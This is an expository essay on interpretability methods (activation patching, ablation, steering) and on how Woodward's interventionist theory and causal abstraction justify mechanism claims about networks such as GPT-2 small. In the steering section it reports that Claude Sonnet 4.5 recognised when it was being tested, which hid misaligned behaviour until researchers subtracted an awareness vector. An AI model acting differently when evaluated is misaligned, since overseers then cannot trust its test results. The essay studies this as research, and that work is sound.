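# Interventions on Continuous Activations as Evidence for Mechanisms in Neural Networks

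## Networks as causal systems that can be changed from inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, not only by comparing inputs with outputs. Much of its evidence comes from interventions. A researcher runs a network on an input, overwrites part of its internal state partway through, lets the computation continue, and observes how the output changes. Researchers conclude from such results that part of the network does a certain job, or that the whole network carries out a certain algorithm. Whether the results support such strong conclusions depends partly on facts about neural networks and partly on one's account of causation.

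A feedforward network, the simplest kind of network, takes in a vector (a list of real numbers) and applies a sequence of fixed functions, each of which turns the previous vector into a new one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as the recursion a₀ = x and aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁) for each layer k from 1 to L, where x is the input and a_L is the output. Each fₖ typically multiplies its input by a table of learned numbers, the weights, and then applies a simple non-linear function. The activation of a part of the network is the number or vector that part computes on a given input.

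*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a very small network with four inputs, two middle layers of four units each, and one output. Its non-linear function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The first unit of the first middle layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the second computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). A unit in the next layer adds the two, so its activation is the distance between x₁ and x₂. When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the first two units have activations of 2 and 0, and the unit that adds them has an activation of 2.

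Most language models are transformers, which have the same layered form with some extra structure. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it. Some of the additions come from attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and some from small feedforward networks, which work on one position at a time. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. Because the stream is a sum, each head's contribution is a separate term that a researcher can replace without editing the others.

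Researchers can inspect every step of a neural network's computation because it runs as a computer program. In the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library built for such work, one command runs GPT-2 small and saves every internal activation along with the logits. The same input gives the same numbers each time, and an edit in one run does not affect the next. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a science of the mind with unlimited power to record and alter brain activity, and point out that researchers often have this power over artificial networks, limited only by computing resources.

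A site is the place in a network where an experimenter intervenes. It can be one unit, one head's output, or a whole layer at one token. It can also be a direction in activation space that doesn't align with any single unit. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that such directions have become popular sites, although finding them takes extra machinery on top of the network.

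### Causal models and interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and one function per variable that sets its value given the values of the others. These functions determine the arrows in the causal diagram. Y is a parent of X, with an arrow from Y to X, if changing Y alone can change the output of X's function. If the arrows form no loops, the model has exactly one solution, which can be found by starting with the variables that have no parents and working forward.

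A neural network fits this definition without adjustment. The variables are its activations, which take real values, and its weights define the functions.

The basic kind of intervention, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call hard, replaces a variable's function with a constant. The network then recomputes only the variables downstream. If someone sets the first unit in the small network above to 5, that unit no longer depends on the inputs, and the unit above it changes from 2 to 5. The inputs are still 3 and 1, and the second unit still holds 0.

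Textbook examples of intervention often involve a switch, where the only thing to do with a variable that is on is to turn it off. Here the experimenter could have chosen 5, or 2.1, or minus a million, and where the site is a vector there is a whole space of many dimensions to choose from. The usual measure of an effect keeps this choice in view. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues write the indirect effect of a site z on input x as

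IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where m is the readout (the number that the researcher uses to measure behaviour), z₁ is the value that the site takes by itself on x, and "do" marks a value put there by force. So the effect belongs to a pair of values. A different z₂ may well give a different number, and nothing in the formula says by how much.

### A patching experiment, step by step

The best-known test bed is indirect object identification, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. Given an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the model should continue with "Mary". The paper measures performance by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name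 had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.5 means that the right name is about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.

The readout measures only the choice between two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a much lower accuracy for the same model on the same task, 79.7%, because it requires the name to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, including reasonable continuations such as "the" and "them". The narrower measure is better for studying how the model picks between Mary and John, since it cancels anything that raises both names' scores equally.

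Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. The method needs two prompts and three runs (*PatchLens*, 2026, a guide for non-experts). In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model first processes the original, or clean, sentence, and the logit difference is 3.55 on average. It then processes a second sentence in which the two people have changed roles: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The researchers save the outputs of four attention heads from this run. They call these the S-Inhibition heads because the heads seem to keep later heads from attending to the subject, S, of the second clause. Finally, the model processes the clean sentence again, but the researchers replace the outputs of those four heads with the saved ones, and the later layers recompute using these values.

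The logit difference in the patched run is −3.16. The input sentence has not changed and "Mary" is still the right answer, but "John" now has the higher logit, by almost as much as "Mary" did before.

Wang and colleagues did not stop at one replacement. They suspected that the four heads carry two kinds of information, namely which name is the subject and where in the sentence that name first stood, and they built further sets of second sentences that altered one and not the other. These are the average logit differences they found:

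| Name information in the copied outputs | Position as in the clean sentence | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The subject's own name | 3.55 (same as no patch) | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other person's name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The effects of position and name are approximately additive. If position is scored as 1 or −1 and name as 1, 0 or −1, the logit difference is roughly 2.31 times the position score plus 0.99 times the name score, with an average error of 7% of the clean value. This formula is much more informative than the finding that the heads make a difference, but it is fitted to only six averages.

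### Ablation and steering

Patching is one of several ways to overwrite a site. Another, ablation, aims to remove all of the site's information by replacing its value with zero, an average, or a random sample. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, since later parts may rely on a site's usual level as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results and instead used averages computed over sentences with three unrelated names. Such an average removes information about which name a head indicates but keeps the information that it indicates a name.

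Patching, unlike ablation, lets the experimenter choose which property of a prompt to test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example "The Colosseum is in". Ablating a site will disturb the model if the site matters for the prompt's language, the landmark, or the fact that the prompt asks about a location. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and holds the other two fixed. However, it will not detect a site whose activations are the same for both prompts, even if the model depends on that site.

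Steering adds a vector to whatever value the site has computed, so the resulting state still depends on the input. It is therefore not a hard intervention, but it is an intervention in the broader sense used by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, in which an intervention may turn a variable's old function into any new one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes a practical case. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before release, the measured rate had fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with this awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The edit was useful even without a full account of how the model recognises a test.

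### One site or several

Researchers looking for the relevant parts of a network usually patch each site in turn, which can mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that gives the right result only if A and B both supply the right information. Copying A's good activation into a run where everything is wrong improves nothing, since B is still wrong, but copying A's bad activation into a good run breaks the result. If C needs only one of the two, a single good copy repairs the bad run, and a single bad copy leaves the good run intact. Copying from good to bad therefore tests whether a site is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying from bad to good tests whether it is needed to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. *PatchLens* has a rule of thumb that if the patched output does not change, the relevant information was elsewhere, but this is wrong when C needs both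 A and B and only A's good activation is copied into the bad run.

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues identified three heads, the Name Movers, that copy the right name to the output. Replacing the direct contribution of any one of them, with the other heads frozen, greatly lowered the logit difference. But when the researchers ablated all three together and let the rest of the network respond, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do little of this copying in an ordinary run took over.

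Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, raise a related worry about reusing measured effects. Suppose that patching one head moves the logit difference by 0.5. A researcher explaining the whole circuit would want to use the same figure when some earlier head has also changed. Patching one site at a time cannot in general show whether the figure still holds in that case, because such experiments rarely reach the states in which both heads have changed independently. Testing this requires setting both sites in the same run.

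### Three claims from one result

The fall from 3.55 to −3.16 can serve as evidence for claims of quite different strength, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The edit claim is that copying specific activations from one set of sentences into another changed the output by a measured amount. This is the result of a calculation, so only a programming error could make it wrong.

The site claim is that the S-Inhibition heads contribute to the model's picking the indirect object. This goes beyond the intervention results because it concerns ordinary runs without intervention, and usually untested sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold only for the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction for a chat model that refuses harmful requests. If changing an activation changes how often the model refuses, one may conclude that intervening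 there alters refusal under the tested conditions, but not yet that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will withstand new attempts to get round it.

The algorithm claim is that the network implements a particular procedure. Wang and colleagues proposed one with three steps: find all the names in the sentence, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the name that is left. They tied these steps to groups of attention heads in a circuit of 26. The claim is about what the intermediate states represent and how one leads to the next, and it has consequences for cases far from the original experiment.

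The evidence for this account was good but incomplete. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues then removed further heads from both the circuit and the full model to test whether they would still behave alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst choices found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference. The researchers also added a sentence to the prompts so that both names occurred twice. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then hands over the milk. The model now preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% before, so the algorithm had helped them find a real weakness. But taken literally, the algorithm's three steps leave no name to output on such a prompt, so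 they do not explain how GPT-2 small still chooses correctly about three times in four.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues observe that in an obvious sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about a network, because the weights and functions account for every aspect of its behaviour. Anyone who has them can work out the result of any edit. So two researchers could agree on the outcome of every possible patch to GPT-2 small and still disagree about whether the model removes duplicated names. They would be disagreeing about whether a higher-level description, a short procedure in human terms, is true of the arithmetic or only a pleasing story about it.

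Continuous states make this harder to settle. Each of the four S-Inhibition heads writes a vector of 768 real numbers, and for any one clean sentence the experiment covered only a handful of the infinitely many possible replacements. What justifies inferring the algorithm claim from the edit claim?

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, extends to a network's activations by way of causal abstraction. This is a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one under which matching interventions have matching effects. Joshi and colleagues hold that interventions establish little about mechanism until researchers state what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow, and which rival hypotheses their evidence cannot distinguish. Pragmatists, with whom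 the Google DeepMind team has much in common, reply that nobody needs to find a unique mechanism so long as an explanation predicts what the network does and continues to do so in new cases.

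## The case that interventionism already covers continuous states

Textbooks explain Woodward's theory with examples such as switches, pills and gunshots, which suggests that it suits only causes that are either present or absent. Activations vary continuously, so if the theory could handle only such causes, it would not support the inferences that Geiger, Harding and Icard want to draw from patching.

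Interventionism's central definition is about variables. Woodward's *Mechanisms revisited* (2011) defines X as causally relevant to Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change the value of Y, or the probability distribution over its values. This requires only one intervention that changes Y, in one set of background circumstances. Most of the theory is about what counts as an intervention and what more one can say about a cause that passes this test.

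### What counts as an intervention

A falling barometer often precedes a storm, because low air pressure causes both. Moving the needle by hand does nothing to the weather. But a person might check the air pressure first and set the needle to match, and the needle would then still predict the storm even though someone had moved it on purpose. A definition of intervention has to exclude this case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward gives four conditions on an intervention I on X with respect to Y:

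- M1: I is the only cause of X, so that X no longer depends on whatever used to determine it.
- M2: I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M3: No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M4: I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

M3 excludes the person who consults the air pressure. M2 excludes placebo effects, in which giving a patient a drug helps only through the patient's expectations. None of the conditions limits how many values X can take.

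Replacing an activation meets all four conditions if X is the activation itself. The overwritten site no longer depends on earlier layers, and the program affects everything else only through that site. M3 is less obvious, because researchers usually write the second prompt to match the clean one, and the clean prompt also affects the output through every site they leave alone. But they compare two runs on the same clean prompt, so the routes that bypass the site carry the same values in both.

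The conditions use causal language, and Woodward accepts that they cannot reduce causation to non-causal terms. He thinks this circularity is harmless because testing whether X causes Y requires only other causal knowledge, such as whether the intervention I affects Y by a route other than through X. In a neural network, we can get that knowledge from the weights.

The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger would drop the conditions and imagine that a miracle gives X a new value. Woodward replies, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, that the two approaches differ in some cases. Suppose that a variable is 1 for a kitten and 0 for a lizard. Changing its value on paper changes whether the animal is warm-blooded, but nobody has a coherent idea of turning a lizard into a kitten. Woodward sees advantages in requiring that an intervention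 be possible, in the sense that we can use a well-grounded theory to describe it and work out what would follow. Activations qualify on either view, because the same site can hold 2 or 5 and the network's equations give the result.

### Direct, total and contributing causes

In the earlier small network, a third unit adds the activations of two others to give the distance between x₁ and x₂. When x₂ is 1, changing x₁ from 3 to −1 leaves the distance at 2, because the first unit falls from 2 to 0 while the second rises from 0 to 2. A researcher who tried only those two values would see no effect. But setting x₁ to 4 changes the distance to 3, and one such change is enough to make x₁ a total cause of the distance.

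X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while separate interventions hold every other variable in the model fixed. The input x₁ is not a direct cause of the third unit, since the third unit cannot change while the two units below it stay fixed, but each of those two units is. A contributing cause affects Y along a particular route. If the researcher holds the second unit at 0 and then sets x₁ to −1, the distance falls to 0, which shows that x₁ contributes through the first unit.

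The effects along two routes can also cancel completely. Let Z = 2X and Y = 3Z − 6X. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 6 through Z and lowers it by 6 directly, so no intervention on X alone changes Y. X is a direct cause of Y but not a total cause.

These distinctions match what experimenters do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gene with a backup, a second gene that is normally inactive but takes over when the first fails. To detect the first gene's role, a geneticist keeps the second inactive and then varies the first. The Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small have the same kind of backup, and freezing the other heads corresponds to keeping the second gene inactive.

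### Two values as a special case

The theory has a binary reputation partly because of neuron diagrams, in which philosophers draw circles that either fire or stay silent. A neuron E that fires when B stimulates it, unless D inhibits it, has the equation E = B(1 − D), with 1 for firing and 0 for silence. Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, uses such diagrams to explain the theory and observes that one can easily add values to distinguish different ways of firing. Hall also quotes Woodward's description of variables as properties or magnitudes that can take more than one value. Woodward treats two-valued variables as familiar from philosophers' examples.

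Woodward's other examples often use real-valued variables. Read causally, the equation Y = aX + U means that an intervention changing X by dx will change Y by a·dx. He also uses such equations to show why correlations are not enough. Suppose Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = (b + ac)X + W, where W = cU + V. The new equation fits every observation of X, Y and Z exactly as well as the old one, but the old one implies that an intervention on Y will change Z, and the new one implies that it will not.

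Interventionism allows causes to be continuous variables, so it is not built on binary causes, as the charge holds. The charge is closer to true of the theory's minimal test for causation, which a continuous variable can pass using only two of its values. Woodward grants that the bare claim that X causes Y is relatively uninformative. Scientists usually want to know which changes in X go with which changes in Y, so they write a function, Y = F(X, Z), that describes how Y would respond to interventions on X and on other variables.

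Woodward, too, defines the size of an effect as a difference between two settings, but always in a given background. The background matters when the function is not linear. In the small network, for example, raising x₁ from 3 to 4 increases the distance by 1 if x₂ is 1 but reduces it by 1 if x₂ is 10.

Claims about a range of values are more demanding. Suppose that Y = 3 if and only if X = 1.5, and that X is in fact 1.5. Consider the claim that Y equals 3 because X lies between 1 and 3. The corresponding counterfactual is that if X were between 1 and 3, Y would equal 3. An influential account evaluates counterfactuals in the possible situation most like the actual one, which makes this one true. Woodward judges it false, because interventions that set X to other values in that range would not give Y = 3. An interventionist claim about a region of activation space must therefore hold at every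 point in it.

### How causes differ in degree

Interventionists hold that an explanation is good to the extent that it answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* (2023) states that one generalisation has more explanatory power than another if it answers a wider range of these questions.

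A generalisation can answer them only if it is invariant, meaning it still holds when its variables change. A spring's force is proportional to how far someone stretches it only up to a point, but the relation is still explanatory within that range. Woodward's *Law and Explanation in Biology* argues that explanations need invariance but not laws of nature. In Hall's summary, a relation that does not hold under any changes to its own variables explains nothing, and one that also holds when its surroundings change is better still. By this standard, the additive formula for position and name in Wang and colleagues' patches explains something. It approximately describes what happens under six kinds of intervention, though nothing yet supports using it for a position score of 0.5 or 4.

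Woodward's *Causation in biology* (2010) discusses two other ways in which causes differ, specificity and proportionality. A dimmer is a more specific cause than an ordinary light switch because its settings produce many levels of brightness, while the switch only turns the lamp on or off. This distinction gives researchers a reason to go beyond ablation. A site whose ablation spoils a model's answer about the capital of France may act only as a switch. But if replacing the site's activation with those from prompts about Kenya and Peru makes the model answer "Nairobi" and "Lima", the site controls which answer appears.

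Proportionality concerns how finely one should describe a cause. In the standard example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. It seems better to say that it pecked because the target was red, since the exact shade was irrelevant. Woodward's original principle says that the description of a cause should convey accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and should not distinguish between states of the cause that make no difference to the effect.

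The right level of detail for a cause therefore depends on the effect being explained. In Wang and colleagues' six averages, the logit difference is positive whenever the copied outputs carry the original position information and negative whenever they carry the reversed information, regardless of the name. An explanation of why GPT-2 small on average prefers "John" to "Mary" after a patch should therefore cite position alone. Explaining why one patch gives −0.99 and another −3.16 requires the name as well, because both patches reverse the position information.

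The second part of the principle is too strict for continuous variables. A ReLU unit gives 0 for every negative input, so infinitely many of its input states make no difference to its output. The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagine a real-valued X for which 3 and 22 both lead to Y = 6. If X is 3, the second part implausibly implies that "X was either 3 or 22" explains Y better than "X was 3". Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, reports that Woodward accepted the criticism and dropped this part. Here continuous states forced a small change in the theory, whose revised principle favours whichever variables show more fully how the effect depends on its causes.

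### The objection about variables

The most serious objection to the theory concerns how variables are chosen. All these standards compare variables that someone has already proposed, and Woodward requires only that a variable have at least two values. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) argues that the standards therefore fail to pick out the explanations that scientists actually give. This problem has little to do with continuity, though continuous states make it worse.

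Franklin-Hall's argument uses increasingly strange variables. One has only the values "scarlet" and "cyan". Scarlet goes with pecking and cyan with not pecking, so the match is perfect and the original principle gives no reason to prefer "red". A pigeon may also peck if someone tickles it, feeds it or stimulates its cerebellum. Requiring a variable to cover all the circumstances that matter would therefore favor "red, or tickled, or fed, or stimulated" over "red", though no scientist would cite that variable.

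Franklin-Hall argues that requiring stability would not rule out the long list. A stable relation needs few background conditions, and the list needs many, such as light for seeing the target and moving air for smelling the food. But those conditions can be written into the variable, giving values such as "red with the light on, or food with the air moving, and so on". The resulting variable meets every standard but conveys little more than that the pigeon was in a situation in which it would peck.

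Both kinds of variable are easy to build in a network. A patching experiment with one pair of prompts compares one vector with another, just as Franklin-Hall's first variable compares scarlet with cyan. An overly broad variable could classify every possible state of GPT-2 small's entire residual stream after the first layer by whether the model later prefers "Mary" or "John". Because everything later in the model depends on that state, the variable predicts the model's preference perfectly under every intervention on that layer, but it reveals nothing about how the model chooses a name.

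Blanchard replies that interventionists can stop at "red" because they want an explanation to show what changes would have altered the outcome. "Red" conveys everything that "scarlet rather than cyan" does, and adds that any other non-red colour would also have prevented the peck. The long list does not improve on "red" in the same way. It implies that the pigeon would not have pecked if someone had removed the red target and made sure the bird was neither tickled nor fed, but it leaves out that changing the colour alone would have been enough.

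The reply works for pigeons because colour, tickling and food can vary independently. It is less effective for the border variable, because the vectors on one side of the border are alternative states of a single layer, just as scarlet and crimson are alternative colours of a single target. Blanchard's reasoning favours grouping such alternatives. It would count against grouping them only if someone had already divided the vector into independent parts, such as one for position and one for name, and dividing it is a choice of variables. Blanchard also limits the argument to single events, whereas interpretability researchers usually want to explain a general pattern. Blanchard thinks a complete list is a perfectly good answer to the general question of why pigeons peck.

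Woodward's *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2015) starts from the fact that different variables can lead to different causal conclusions, and defends several criteria for choosing among them. His *Explanatory autonomy* (2018) adds the idea of conditional irrelevance. As *Autonomy generalised* develops it, low-level details may matter in general but stop mattering once the higher-level facts are fixed. To test for this in GPT-2 small, a researcher could copy in the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from an unrelated sentence with the same position and name information. If the logit difference changed a good deal, the position and name variables would have left something out. But the border variable passes any version of this test that measures only which name the model prefers.

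Franklin-Hall sees two ways to narrow the choice of variables. One is to require that they represent natural properties, which fits poorly with Woodward's wish to avoid metaphysics. The other is to appeal to human interests. In the philosopher John Campbell's version of this, the preferred variables are those that people can already manipulate. That may favour psychology over neurophysiology, since it is easier to change people's minds by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons. But Campbell's criterion cannot narrow the choice in a neural network, where researchers can set any activation they like.

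### Interventionism applied to language models

Millière and Buckner give the fullest philosophical defence of these experiments in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. They begin with the weakness of probing, in which researchers train a separate classifier to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. Probing tests only whether the activations carry information about that property. Suppose someone throws block letters into a pond and a device identifies the word from the ripples. The ripples carry information about the word, but that is no reason to think the pond represents it. On the account of representation they adopt, an activation pattern must also influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and the model must be able to get the represented feature wrong.

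An intervention can show that the model uses it. If copying a component's activation from "The capital of France is" into a run on "The capital of Germany is" makes the model answer "Paris", then, they argue, the component probably encodes information that helps to produce the answer. This is more than the claim that the component matters, and less than an algorithm. They introduce Woodward's theory through the definition of a direct cause, with all other variables held fixed, but an ordinary patch lets the later layers recompute and so measures something closer to a total effect. (Whether the theory also covers the relation between a mechanism and its own parts, which philosophers call mutual manipulability, is a further dispute.)

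Proponents' best example of a targeted intervention concerns BERT, an older Google language model, and how verbs agree with their subjects. In "The keys that the man holds are", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys" although "man" is closer. Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes to separate words inside a relative clause, such as "that the man holds", from words outside it. Each probe defines a border in activation space. The researchers hid the main verb and moved BERT's representation of it to either side of the border, so that it encoded the verb as inside or outside the clause. If BERT uses clause boundaries as linguists would expect, moving the representation towards "inside" should cause more agreement errors, and moving it towards "outside" should cause fewer. Because this prediction specifies the direction of the effect, it is harder to satisfy by accident than a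 prediction that something will change.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues (2021) used models trained on instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. They took one text in which the first beaker ends up empty and one in which the second does, and combined parts of the models' internal representations of the two texts. The models' continuations were then consistent with both beakers being empty more often than continuations from either representation alone, though not always. Millière and Buckner conclude only that the models represent each beaker's state approximately. The same edits failed in a control network of similar complexity with random weights.

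Interventions can support more than one choice of variables, as they do for Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues (2023) used non-linear probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's activations. When they edited the activations to match a different board, the predicted moves changed accordingly. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then found that linear probes were enough if each square was classified as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. Simple vector arithmetic based on these categories also changed the predicted moves. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other, and interventions support both. The second seems better because it is simpler, but Woodward's definition of a cause does not include simplicity.

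In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) examines the same difficulty in systems of linear equations. Two sets of variables can describe one system equivalently, which suggests that neither is the correct one. Eberhardt then asks how far a preference for simple systems, or for variables that people can intervene on, would help in choosing between them.

### Comparison values and clean changes

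After choosing the variables, researchers must still choose which of their values to compare. Hall proposes that each system has a default state, and that we imagine the system in that state when we ask what would have happened otherwise. If Suzy had not thrown a rock at the window, she would have been standing idle, and a neuron that had not fired would have stayed dormant. An activation has no such default state. Zero is not neutral, and an average over prompts depends on the prompts. Woodward's definition of an effect works for any pair of values and does not favor any one pair, so researchers must state which comparison answers their question.

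An experimenter also may not be able to change only the variable of interest. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses total cholesterol, which is a poor choice of cause because it combines several kinds of cholesterol, and raising one kind may affect the heart differently from raising another. An instruction to raise the total is therefore ambiguous. An instruction to set the coordinate along a direction in activation space to 5 is ambiguous in the same way, because infinitely many vectors have that coordinate. Experimenters usually resolve the ambiguity by leaving the perpendicular part of the vector unchanged.

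This is a clean change only if the network stores its other information in the perpendicular part. Millière and Buckner explain that networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which forces the features' directions to overlap. Suppose two features have directions 60 degrees apart, and later layers read each feature by projecting the vector onto its direction. Adding 2 units along the first direction then raises the reading of the second feature by 1. This edit still meets all four of Woodward's conditions as an intervention on the whole vector, but it violates M4 as an intervention on the first feature, because it also changes the second and any change in the output could be due to either.

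## Causal abstraction as the link between activations and algorithms

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small works on names, but the network has no variable for a name, only vectors of real numbers. We can use Woodward's theory to define causation between variables in the algorithm and, separately, between activations in the network. But the theory doesn't specify how the two must be related for the algorithm to be true of the network.

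Causal abstraction is meant to fill this gap. A researcher pairs states of the network with states of the algorithm, and interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm, then checks whether paired interventions always lead to paired results. Geiger, Harding and Icard place the idea in an older debate about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Early accounts required only a mapping under which the system's changes of state match the computation's, and critics showed that this is far too easy to satisfy. The philosopher David Chalmers then required the system's parts to have the right causal relations to one another, and causal abstraction is a way to make that requirement exact.

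### When two causal models agree

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, gave the requirement a general form, which they called an exact transformation. Geiger, Harding and Icard use a version without probabilities. Let L be a detailed, low-level causal model, such as a network, and let H be a simpler, high-level one, such as an algorithm. Write Lᵢ for L after an intervention i, and Run(Lᵢ) for the complete list of values that its variables then take. Two functions connect the models: τ (tau) turns a list of values for L into a list of values for H, and ω (omega) turns interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if

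τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, someone intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result. On the right, someone translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same place.

The functions must also reach every state and every permitted intervention of H, so that every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network. In addition, ω must preserve the way interventions build on one another. In an example from Rubenstein and colleagues, someone can remove one of two light bulbs from a room and then also remove the second. In a higher-level model of the room, the counterpart of removing both bulbs must include the counterpart of removing the first.

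Total cholesterol, the ambiguous cause from the debate about variable choice, fails the test. Suppose the risk of heart disease equals LDL cholesterol minus HDL cholesterol. One diet raises LDL by 10 and another raises HDL by 10. Both raise the total by 10, so ω must map both to the same intervention on the total. But the first diet raises the risk by 10 and the second lowers it by 10, so a model in which the total is the only cause can match at most one of these effects. The conflict disappears if the second diet is not a permitted intervention. Whether one model is an exact transformation of another therefore depends on which interventions are permitted.

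Applying two exact transformations in sequence gives another exact transformation. Geiger, Harding and Icard use this fact to build their account of implementation from two simpler operations, grouping variables and changing coordinates.

### Grouping activations into variables

In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of activations, and the groups do not overlap. A function for each group maps the joint values of its activations to a value of the corresponding variable. Activations outside the groups have no counterpart in the algorithm. The groups and functions determine both τ and ω, since an intervention that sets every activation in a group corresponds to setting the algorithm's variable to the function's output for those values. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the resulting τ and ω form an exact transformation.

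Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every such grouping can be built from three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Merging values gives a continuous system discrete states, because infinitely many vectors can all count as the single value "same".

Their main example is a task that psychologists have long used to test abstract thought. A subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, which they are if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, a pair of identical shapes and a pair of identical faces are alike. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, while pigeons have not shown that they can. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, and B₂ does the same for the second pair. The answer is "alike" if B₁ equals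 B₂.

The small ReLU network that computes the distance between x₁ and x₂ carries out this algorithm when its four inputs are all 0 or 1. Its first two units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), add up to a = |x₁ − x₂|, and the other two units of the first layer do the same for x₃ and x₄, which gives b = |x₃ − x₄|. The second layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output unit multiplies these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 and adds them up, which gives

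|a − b| − 0.99(a + b).

This sum then goes through a final ReLU. A value of at most 0 means "alike", and a positive value means "not alike".

To match this with the algorithm, we assign the first two units of the first layer to B₁ and the other two to B₂. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. The function for each group checks whether its two units are equal. At least one of the two is 0 on any input, so they are equal only when both are 0, which means the corresponding input pair matches.

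| a | b | Sum before the final ReLU | Network's answer | B₁ and B₂ | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | alike | 1, 1 | alike |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | not alike | 1, 0 | not alike |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | not alike | 0, 1 | not alike |
| 1 | 1 | −1.98 | alike | 0, 0 | alike |

The definition requires the network and the algorithm to agree under interventions, not only on ordinary inputs. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), a is 1, b is 0 and the answer is "not alike". Copying in the first two units from a run in which the first pair matches sets both units to 0, so a becomes 0 and the network's answer changes to "alike". The corresponding intervention in the algorithm sets B₁ to 1. B₂ is already 1, so the algorithm's answer also changes to "alike". Any patch between inputs of zeros and ones leaves a and b at 0 or 1, so the four rows of the table cover every such experiment.

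### What real-valued inputs change

The network also accepts inputs other than 0 and 1. Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.001. Both pairs are mismatched, so the algorithm outputs "alike". But the network's sum is 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001, or about 0.008, so it outputs "not alike". When a is the larger difference, the sum equals 0.01a − 1.99b, which is positive whenever b is less than 1/199 of a. The same holds with a and b exchanged, so the network and the algorithm give different answers whenever both pairs differ but the smaller difference is less than 1/199 of the larger.

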